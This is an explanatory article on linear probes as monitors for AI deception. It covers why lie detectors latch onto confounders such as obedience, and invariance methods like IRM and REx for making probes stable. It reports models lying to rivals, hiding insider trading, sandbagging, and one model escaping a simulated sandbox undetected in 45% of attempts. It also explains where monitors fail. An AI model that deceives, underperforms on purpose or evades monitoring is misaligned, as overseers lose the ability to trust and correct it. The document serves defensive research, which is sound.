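# Finding concept directions that stay stable across contexts and distribution shifts

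## Concept directions, probes and why they fail on new data

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space along which examples that have some property, such as being false, separate from examples that lack it. Researchers look for these directions with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. They hope to use probes as monitors. For example, a deception probe could run alongside a deployed model and flag when it lies. But a direction that separates the two classes almost perfectly on one dataset often does much worse on another, and sometimes ranks the classes backwards. Statisticians have a method for the same problem in other fields, called invariant prediction, which uses several differing datasets and keeps only the relations that hold in all of them. Whether it works inside language models is an open question.

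### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors, including those of earlier tokens, and adds it to what it received:

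hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + update from layer l

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Much of the field works on the hypothesis that a concept appears as a shift in a consistent direction in this space. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) lists honesty, emotion and the refusal of requests among the properties that earlier studies found in this form. Extracting a direction requires labelled examples, a choice of layer, and a way to reduce a passage of many tokens to one vector x, commonly by averaging over the tokens or using only the last one.

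The simplest recipe then takes the difference of class means. With μ₊ the mean activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, and the score of a new activation is θ·x.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also describe a refinement that scores with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway.

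Logistic regression chooses a weight vector w and an offset b so that σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), approximates the probability that x is a positive example. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, it minimizes

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + ½‖w‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. Logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token is the most studied kind of probe, according to Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*.

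Suppose activations had two coordinates. The first responds weakly and noisily to falsehood, and the second responds strongly to disobedience, where an answer breaks an instruction. In the training data, every false answer is also disobedient. Two false answers have activations (2, 4) and (0, 4), with mean (1, 4), and two true ones have (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with mean (0, 0). The difference of means is θ = (1, 4). Logistic regression on the same four points gives w ≈ (0.17, 0.96) and b ≈ −2.0, which puts even more weight on disobedience relative to falsehood. Weakening the regularization penalty turns the direction towards (0, 1), which ignores falsehood altogether.

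### A lie detector that detects disobedience

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every positive example scores below every negative one. The probe θ = (1, 4) has an AUROC of 1 on its four training points.

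An environment is one dataset or context whose distribution differs from the others, such as a topic, a prompt format or a persona. To measure transfer, we train a probe in one environment and score it in another without retraining. Below, we compare the toy probe with a direction that uses only the first coordinate, in a new environment where the false answers obey the instruction and the true ones break it.

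| Environment | Answer | Activation | Score with (1, 4) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | false, disobedient | (2, 4) | 18 | 2 |
| Training | false, disobedient | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |
| Training | true, obedient | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Training | true, obedient | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| New | false, obedient | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| New | false, obedient | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| New | true, disobedient | (1, 4) | 17 | 1 |
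| New | true, disobedient | (−1, 4) | 15 | −1 |

The AUROC of (1, 4) falls from 1 in the training environment to 0 in the other. The AUROC of (1, 0) is 0.75 in both, since it orders three of the four pairs correctly. Disobedience is a confounder because it goes along with falsehood in the training data but not everywhere. Choosing a detector by its training AUROC alone would therefore select (1, 4), the worse of the two.

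Real probes make this mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" with the instruction to answer in square brackets. The test compared a correct answer that broke the instruction, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". A truth probe fitted on plain statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary scored an AUROC of 0.070, and a version adapted to chat format scored 0.105. The same two probes scored 0.982 and 1.000 on a different test, in which the false answer was the more probable one, so they could still separate true from false answers in some settings. All but one of the other earlier probes in the comparison also scored below chance on the bracket test, and the remaining one ranked every false answer above every true one on another test.

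To explain why a probe trained on statements about cities picks up obedience, Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest makes a false statement resemble a broken rule inside the model. The chat-format data may also link the two more directly, because the user asks the model to state a fact and a false statement doesn't follow that instruction.

Ordinary training, formally called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does not prevent this. It pools all the training data and chooses the parameters with the smallest average error. Using anything that predicts the label across most of the pool lowers that average, whether or not it also does so in other data. Logistic regression on pooled data is a standard example, and the difference of means has the same weakness. If a tenth of the examples in each class came from the new environment in the table, the difference of means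 would move only from (1, 4) to (1, 3.2), and its AUROC in that environment would still be 0.

Held-out examples from the training environment don't expose the error either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and should report it truthfully to an ally and reversed to a rival. In ally conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either. In rival conversations they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the prescribed answer. On a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true bit in rival conversations at the final layer. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally conversations but scored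 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. The game is artificial, with one-letter or one-digit answers and, in the main experiments, the secret given in the prompt. The results show that a probe with a perfect validation score can be almost completely inverted on new data, but not how often this happens in practice.

### The result that made probes look usable

Much of the current interest in probes as monitors goes back to *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026), the study's main method uses two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted the same simple factual statement as the model's reply to each prompt and recorded the activation at every token of the reply except the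 last five. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these activations which prompt preceded the reply.

Both classes contain the same replies, so wording cannot separate them, and cutting the last five tokens usually removes the point at which the statement turns out to be true or false. This leaves only the differences the prompt caused inside the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried other contrasts. One used short role-plays in which a character has a concrete reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Another subtracted the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?"

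The probe was trained on replies stating school-level facts, and the tests were far from that data. In one, the model acts as a trader and has to report whether it used inside information. In another, it has already hidden the trade, and someone asks it to confirm that it made no such trade. There were also role-plays and a sandbagging test, in which the model is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks. Jayabahu reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception. An AUROC of 0.96 means that the probe scores a deceptive response above an honest one in 96 of 100 random pairs.

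Probes scored lower in later tests. When Natarajan and colleagues applied the honest-or-deceptive prompt pair to Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set of questions where the model knows the answer but is under pressure to lie. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on the role-plays with Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.874 on the request to confirm, 0.706 on the trading report and 0.606 on sandbagging. When they trained probes directly on each of those datasets, the scores were between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was there but the role-play probe had found the wrong direction for reading it. Both models are small, which may explain part of the drop. Size doesn't explain all of it, because the probes also did poorly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where von Klinski and colleagues measured 0.170 for the prompt-pair probe and 0.393 for the role-play probe on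 the bracket test.

The label is one likely cause. The prompt-pair probe learns to recognize a deceptive instruction rather than a lie, although the two often occur together. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer and so could not be lies, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

### Why stability matters now

For some time developers have been able to monitor a model more easily by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, but this method is becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible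 reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Monitoring a model's actions alone is not enough. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, and mentions monitoring activations as another option.

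Probes have meanwhile become more competitive with text monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden side tasks. The strongest text monitor that read only actions reached 0.977. Their best probes are larger than a single linear direction and were trained on far broader data than the 2025 set of facts. But a deployed monitor will still be used in contexts that its training data didn't cover, and its users will usually have no labels there to show that it has failed.

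### Reading and steering

A direction can be used to steer a model as well as to read a concept. Reading means computing θ·x without changing the model's activations. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, h + αθ, and running the rest of the model from there to try to change its behavior. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other, because an activation can contain information that later layers don't use.

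Claims about stable reading and stable steering need separate evidence, as Jayabahu's game illustrates. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals read the true bit perfectly in the model that had learned to lie. But adding the probe's direction to the residual stream made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at 1.35 times the typical length of an activation. In a model that lied only because its prompt told it to, on trials where the bit was 1, this direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 0.365 and 0.524. The direction from a worse probe, fitted only on conversations with allies, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. These interventions add the same vector on every trial, so they may make the model more likely to say "1" without changing anything like a belief.

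### Three views

Proponents of invariance methods expect that comparing environments will identify the direction that stays stable when the context changes. One such method, invariant risk minimization, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Von Klinski and colleagues instead propose breaking the link between truth and its confounders in the data before training, after which an ordinary logistic regression may be enough. Similarly, equal shares of the two environments in the table would make the difference of means exactly (1, 0). Natarajan and colleagues doubt that there is a single deception direction, because the model represents different kinds of deception differently, and they recommend matching a separate probe to each threat.

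## The case for invariant prediction

Ordinary training pools examples from every source, so the probe cannot reflect how the sources differ. Proponents of invariant prediction argue that these differences are the best available evidence about which patterns will hold on new data. A confounder's link to the label depends on how the data was collected, so it tends to vary between sources, while the concept's link to the label should stay the same.

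*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. A classifier trained on the pooled photographs will rely on the background and then fail on a cow at the beach. But the change from 80% to 90% shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, whereas the animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries. Shuffling the photographs together hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, did the same when they mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets.

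For a lie detector, the two countries could be a set of plain questions, where true answers nearly always follow the user's instructions, and a set of role-plays, where they do so less often. The argument only works if the link between truth and obedience differs between the two sets. In Jayabahu's ally conversations, truth and obedience always coincide, so dividing the conversations into groups doesn't help an invariance method separate the two.

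*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) extends the argument from classifiers to truth. Language models learn to produce probable text, but improbable things happen, and a lie becomes probable if the training data repeats it often enough. Lopez-Paz proposes judging a statement by whether it holds up under relevant changes of environment, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of objective facts. The essay only sketches how to test this in language models, so it gives a reason to look for invariant directions rather than evidence that they exist. A popular misconception might also look equally true in every topic and persona, and invariance would then not separate it from a fact.

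Stability matters for interpreting directions as well as for monitoring. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), successful steering shows that a direction can be used to control the model, but not that the model uses it as an internal variable for the concept. Transfer across distributions would help support this stronger claim.

### Invariant causal prediction

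Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). Their goal was to find out which of several measured variables directly cause a target Y. If an experimenter changes other variables but leaves the process that produces Y alone, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes does not change. It may change if the set of predictors leaves out a cause or includes an effect of Y. The procedure has four steps:

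1. Choose a set S of candidate variables, which may be empty.
2. Test whether the regression of Y on S has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. One version fits the regression on all environments but one, predicts Y in the remaining one, and checks whether the errors there are larger than chance would explain.
3. Reject S if the test finds a difference, and otherwise accept it.
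4. Repeat this for every possible set, and return only the variables that appear in all the accepted sets.

The last step is an intersection because several sets can pass, and the data do not show which of them is the true set of causes S*. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, then S* passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S* passes, the intersection can only contain members of S*. This gives the guarantee

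P(returned variables ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose that Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, a chain that Arjovsky and colleagues also use. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. In environment A, X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. In environment B, X₁ has variance 2, the noise in X₂ has variance 3, and the noise in Y still has variance 1. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

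| Set | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | none | none | 2 | 3 | reject |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 | reject |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | reject |

ICP returns X₁. Ordinary training would use both variables, because together they give the smallest error in both environments. ICP gives up this accuracy because the best weight on X₂ depends on how noisy X₂ is, and X₂ could be much noisier in a new environment.

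The procedure is conservative. If X₁ had variance 1 in both environments, Y would have variance 2 in both, and both the empty set and {X₁} would pass the test. Their intersection is empty, so ICP would return nothing. With a single environment, it always returns nothing. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Pooling environments can only shrink it, but gives each test more examples. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability and statistical power.

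An intervention is a change to the way a variable gets its value. ICP allows interventions on any variable except Y, and the researcher does not need to know which variables changed. In its basic form, the method assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The simplest condition that guarantees ICP will find every cause is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y, although Peters and colleagues prove that fewer interventions can be enough.

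For a probe, Y is the label, so the rule against interventions on Y means that the label must mean the same thing in every environment. A dataset that labels false statements and another that labels replies to deceptive instructions would not be two environments for the same concept. Researchers also can't sort examples into environments by the label, or by something the label affects, because this can change the relation they want to test.

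### Why activation coordinates are poor candidates

Running ICP on the individual coordinates of an activation would have three problems. The most basic is that a concept direction usually combines many coordinates, and ICP can only keep or drop whole coordinates. In the example above, suppose the model stored X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂ instead of X₁ and X₂. Half the sum of these two coordinates is X₁, so an invariant direction still exists. But either coordinate alone gives different regressions in the two environments, and using both is the same as using X₁ and X₂ together, so ICP would reject every set.

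Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection about images. Causation is more plausible between the objects in a picture than between its pixels, so pixels are awkward variables for a causal graph.

There are also far too many sets to test. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) notes that ICP has to search exhaustively through exponentially many candidates. Even DistilBERT, a small language model with 768 numbers per activation, would give 2⁷⁶⁸ sets, or about 10²³¹. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes in advance or screening the variables first with an ordinary regression. Neither option suits a concept spread over most of the coordinates.

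The last problem is that, strictly speaking, the model's activations do not cause the label. They are effects of the text, and whether a statement about a city is true does not depend on them. Probe datasets also often contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The label then has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns nothing.

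### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the search over sets of variables with a search over representations. Let Φ be a function that turns an activation into a representation, w a classifier that takes this representation as input, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

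This is a two-level problem. The outer level minimizes total loss over the representation Φ and the classifier. The inner level minimizes the loss in each environment separately, with Φ fixed, to check that no other classifier would do better there. If Φ carries information about a confounder, the best classifier will generally differ between environments, and the constraint rules Φ out.

For the squared and logistic losses, the constraint has a simple meaning. Wherever two environments both produce a representation value h, the average label must be the same:

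E[Y | Φ = h] in environment e = E[Y | Φ = h] in environment e′.

Because Φ can combine coordinates, IRM can find the direction that ICP missed when the model stored sums and differences. IRM also tolerates some changes that ICP does not. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the X₁ and X₂ example, the variance of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient on X₁ is 1 in both, so IRM accepts it. ICP rejects it because the errors are more spread out in the second environment.

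IRM does not require activations to cause the label either. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, explain that it can also find stable relations where the label influences the input, provided that class proportions stay the same across environments. A monitor could easily violate this condition. If half the training examples are lies but only one in a thousand deployed answers is, the same score corresponds to a much lower probability of lying in deployment, even when the direction is stable.

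### The two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reduces the problem to a label and two bits. For a lie detector, the label Y would be +1 if an answer is true and −1 if it is false, with equal probability. The first bit, "true", is a noisy internal signal of whether the answer is true, and it disagrees with Y 25% of the time in every environment. The second bit, "as instructed", signals whether the answer follows the instruction. It disagrees with Y 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other.

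Under squared loss, ordinary training predicts the average label for each combination of bits in the pooled data. If both bits are +1, for example, the average is (0.75 × 0.85 − 0.25 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.889, where 0.85 is how often "as instructed" is right in the pool. The full set of predictions is:

| | "as instructed" = +1 | "as instructed" = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| "true" = +1 | 0.889 | −0.308 |
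| "true" = −1 | 0.308 | −0.889 |

The sign of the prediction always follows "as instructed", so the detector ignores the evidence about truth whenever the two bits conflict.

IRM compares the environments instead. When "as instructed" is +1, the average label is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single classifier on that bit is optimal in both environments. A classifier on both bits fails for the same reason, since the average label when both are +1 is 0.929 in one environment and 0.846 in the other. When "true" is +1, the average label is 0.5 in both environments. The only invariant predictors are therefore 0.5 times "true" and the constant 0, and IRM selects the first because its loss is lower.

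Now suppose the detector is deployed with users who mostly instruct the model to lie, so "as instructed" disagrees with the label 90% of the time. Kamath and colleagues measure the loss as half the squared error and obtain 0.985 for ordinary training and 0.375 for IRM. Always predicting 0 would give 0.5, so the ordinary detector does worse than one with no information. The other values below are based on the same error rates.

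| Error rate of "as instructed" | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, IRM | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.945 | 0.750 |
| 20% (training) | 0.269 | 0.375 | 0.880 | 0.750 |
| 90% (new) | 0.985 | 0.375 | 0.145 | 0.750 |

IRM does worse than the ordinary detector on both measures in both training environments, and does better only after the confounder reverses. A developer who expects deployment to resemble the training data should prefer the ordinary detector.

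ICP would not help here because it keeps only what all invariant sets share. The label is balanced in both environments, so the empty set is invariant, as is the set containing "true", and their intersection is empty. IRM instead chooses the most predictive invariant option.

### IRMv1 for a linear probe

Solving an inner minimization for every candidate representation is impractical for large models, so Arjovsky and colleagues introduced an approximation called IRMv1. They let Φ output the final score directly and fix the classifier at w = 1, which is possible because Φ can absorb any rescaling. They then replace the constraint with a penalty:

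minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

If w = 1 is optimal in an environment, the gradient of that environment's loss with respect to w is zero at w = 1. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for invariance, and λ = 0 is ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. But that distance can become very large when the representation contains only a trace of a confounder, because the best classifier compensates for the weak signal with a very large coefficient, whereas the gradient penalty changes smoothly.

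For a linear probe, the model's activations stay fixed and the only thing to learn is a vector v. An offset can be part of v if every activation has an extra coordinate equal to 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, the objective becomes

minimize over v: Σₑ [Rᵉ(v) + λ(v·∇Rᵉ(v))²]

where Rᵉ(v) is the average of log(1 + exp(−y v·x)) over the examples in environment e.

Writing s = v·x for the score, and t for a label that is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, the term inside the squared penalty is

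v·∇Rᵉ(v) = average in e of s(σ(s) − t).

Here σ(s) is the probability that the probe assigns to the positive class. The penalty is zero when, for each environment, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would not lower that environment's loss. The probe therefore must not be overconfident or underconfident overall in any environment.

The two bits show why this exposes a confounder. Suppose a probe's score is +c or −c, depending only on "as instructed". On the pooled data the best c is about 1.73, which corresponds to 85% confidence. But the bit is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so the probe is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second. The term v·∇Rᵉ(v) is −0.087 in the first and +0.087 in the second, and squaring these values keeps them from cancelling. The best c is 2.20 in the first environment and 1.39 in the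 second, so no nonzero c makes both terms zero. A probe that uses only "true" can set c = 1.10, which corresponds to 75% confidence and is optimal in both environments.

Rescaling the scores does not change their ranking, so it does not change the AUROC within an environment. The penalty uses miscalibration to detect reliance on something unstable, but a predictor can have that reliance without being miscalibrated. Each environment contributes only one equation, while v may have thousands of coordinates. The vector v = 0 also satisfies every equation, and only the ordinary loss term keeps the solution away from it. The penalty can make the problem non-convex, so the result may depend on where the optimization starts. IRMv1 finds the right predictor in the success case above, but Kamath and colleagues also found error rates at which the relaxed constraint behind it gives a worse predictor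 than ordinary training.

### Risk extrapolation

We can also use the same information to compare the losses themselves. In the two-bit example, the ordinary detector has losses of 0.167 and 0.269 in the training environments, while the detector that reads "true" has a loss of 0.375 in both. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger et al., 2020) treats a difference in loss between environments as a warning that the loss could grow much further if the environment keeps changing in the same direction.

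In the two-bit example, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% increases the ordinary detector's loss by 0.1023. The loss is linear in the error rate, so raising it from 10% to 90%, as in the reversed environment, increases the loss by eight times as much, 0.818, to 0.985. The loss in the reversed environment can therefore be calculated exactly from the two training losses, without any data from that environment. If the training losses were equal, the same calculation would give no increase.

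Krueger and colleagues propose two objectives. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) minimizes the largest value of

Σₑ λₑRᵉ, where Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λmin.

If λmin is 0, this is the loss in the worst training environment. Negative values allow combinations beyond anything in the training data, and the reversed two-bit environment corresponds to weights of −7 and 8. The other version, V-REx, was simpler and more stable in their experiments. It minimizes

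Σₑ Rᵉ + β·Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

where m is the number of training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty on unequal losses. A probe trained this way may have to become worse in its best environment in order to bring the losses together.

Worst-case training without the negative weights does not achieve this. In every mixture of the two training environments, "as instructed" has an error rate between 10% and 20%, so the bit remains the better signal. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard conditions, minimizing the worst training loss leads to a solution that minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses could also produce.

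Equal losses are the wrong target when some environments are harder than others. In the regression example where the noise in Y has variance 10 or 20, even the correct rule has twice the squared error in the noisier environment. V-REx would penalize that rule, while IRM would not. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. This matters for lie detectors because a direction that tracks truth may still separate true from false statements better in simple arithmetic than in long role-plays.

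V-REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx outperformed IRM on all three versions of an image task with a misleading color. But in a random search over 340 combinations of settings, at one strong level of shift for each version, IRM never beat chance, and REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials.

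### Results on colored digits

That image task is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to test IRM. The classifier must sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the color doesn't match the label for 20% of digits in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The two-bit example is an abstract version of this task, with shape as the bit "true" and color as the bit "as instructed".

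The table combines the results of Arjovsky and colleagues with those of Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings and changed only the penalty.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy after color reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst training environment | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
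| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The invariance methods recover most of what a classifier could achieve without seeing color. However, Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results in their comparison came from tuning on the test environment, which a developer without labels from deployment cannot do. On DomainBed, a suite of image tests for generalization to new environments, they chose settings using only held-out data from the training environments. Ordinary training, IRM and V-REx then scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1% on colored digits. The three methods also performed similarly on the other three datasets tested.

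Choosing λ or β is therefore a serious practical problem. The detector that uses the confounder is more accurate on held-out data from the training environments, as the two-bit table shows, so a developer who selects for accuracy on that data will tend to turn the penalty off. One remedy is to reserve a whole environment for choosing the setting, ideally one where the confounder relates differently to the label.

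### Results on text

Grunenwald and colleagues ran the experiments closest to linear probing. They passed texts through a frozen DistilBERT model, averaged the token vectors, and trained only a linear classifier on the result, using either ordinary training or IRMv1. Because the language model is frozen, any difference in performance comes from the training objective.

They gave three classification tasks a misleading feature. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covered, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. In one experiment, they inserted words associated with one class or another before neutral words such as "the" and "of". The inserted words matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test environment. In another experiment, a hidden random variable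 influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the remaining experiment, they left the texts unchanged and created the correlation by selecting mostly examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label.

Selection is probably the most relevant case for lie detectors, because the choice of which conversations to include in a dataset can by itself make falsehood correlate with disobedience.

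In all nine combinations of task and mechanism, IRMv1 was better on the reversed test data, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and worse on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. This is good evidence that the method can work on frozen language-model activations when the environments differ in the right way. However, DistilBERT is much smaller than the models that need monitoring, and the researchers built the environments around a shortcut they already knew. They also tested shortcuts that are meaningful rather than arbitrary, such as actors' names in film descriptions, and found that these require careful calibration of the penalty. Obedience is also meaningful, so a lie detector may face the same difficulty.

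Earlier results on text, which Grunenwald and colleagues review, were mixed. IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it helped little when the environments were genres of writing, but did better when researchers built environments with different amounts of a known bias. Genres differ in many ways that may be unrelated to the shortcut a classifier uses, and an invariance penalty can only respond to differences that affect that shortcut.

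Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, are more optimistic about natural divisions, because text already comes from distinct sources such as encyclopedias, news and social media. They applied a variant of IRM to the training of language models themselves. Each environment had its own output layer, and the model averaged the layers' predictions. Training alternated between environments, each time updating that environment's layer and the shared model. In one experiment, they continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa on clean Wikipedia articles and on Wikipedia pages full of HTML code, then tested them on clean articles. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lower with this method than with ordinary training, at 4.43 versus 4.71 for DistilBERT and 3.66 versus 3.93 for RoBERTa.

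Peyrard and colleagues also emphasize that when the causal structure is unknown, the choice of environments determines which features count as spurious. If every environment in a lie detector's training data contains only polite answers, a feature that works only for polite answers will look invariant. Personas, topics and prompt formats are useful environments to the extent that they change how falsehood relates to other features the probe might read.

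This still requires less of the developer than labelling every confounder. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM doesn't need annotations of the shortcut, only data divided into environments where the shortcut's link to the label differs. The developer could therefore remove a confounder that nobody had identified, if its link to the label happened to vary across the available environments.

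## The case for balancing the training data instead

A developer who can fix the training data may not need an invariance penalty. Once added or reweighted examples have removed the correlation between a confounder and the label, using the confounder no longer reduces the error, so an ordinary logistic regression has to rely on other features. On this view, probes fail on new data because the concept and its confounders varied together in the training data.

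In the two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues, balancing gives the same answer as IRM. In the pooled data, "as instructed" matches the label 85% of the time. Suppose we multiply the weight of every example where it doesn't match by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, so that the two kinds count equally. Ordinary training then predicts

(0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.5

whenever "true" is +1, whatever the other bit is. This is the predictor that IRM selected, and finding it this way takes only one environment. We could also throw away matching examples until both kinds are equally common, but that would leave only 30% of the data.

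Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. They consider a known attribute whose link to the label can change arbitrarily while everything else stays fixed. If a classifier is the best one for data in which the attribute and the label are independent, its error is the same under every such change, and no classifier has a lower worst-case error over these changes. The proof assumes that the input contains everything relevant to the label in a form the attribute does not affect.

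Their main application is diagnosis from clinical notes, where the attribute is the caregiver who wrote the note. They used a language model to rewrite notes in other caregivers' styles. The resulting classifiers were more accurate on new data than classifiers trained with the invariance methods they tested.

### Perfect aliasing

Reweighting only works if the training set contains some examples where the concept and the confounder disagree. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals has no such examples, so reweighting doesn't work there.

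For conversation i, let tᵢ be the secret bit and aᵢ the answer the task prescribes. With an ally, aᵢ = tᵢ, and with a rival, aᵢ = 1 − tᵢ. If we fit a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe on the same ally conversations, their labels are identical. Logistic regression uses only the activations and labels, so it produces the same probe both times. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

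Now both researchers test the probe on rivals. Let S₁ be its score for a random rival conversation in which the secret bit is 1, and S₀ its score for one in which the bit is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for truth = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the secret bit is 0, so the positive and negative classes swap:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(S₀ > S₁) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

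The sum is P(S₁ > S₀) + P(S₀ > S₁) + P(S₁ = S₀) = 1.

This derivation doesn't depend on the model. A truth AUROC of 0.006 on rivals is the same measurement as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Reversing the probe's sign wouldn't solve the problem, because a probe that ranks ally conversations correctly would then rank them backwards.

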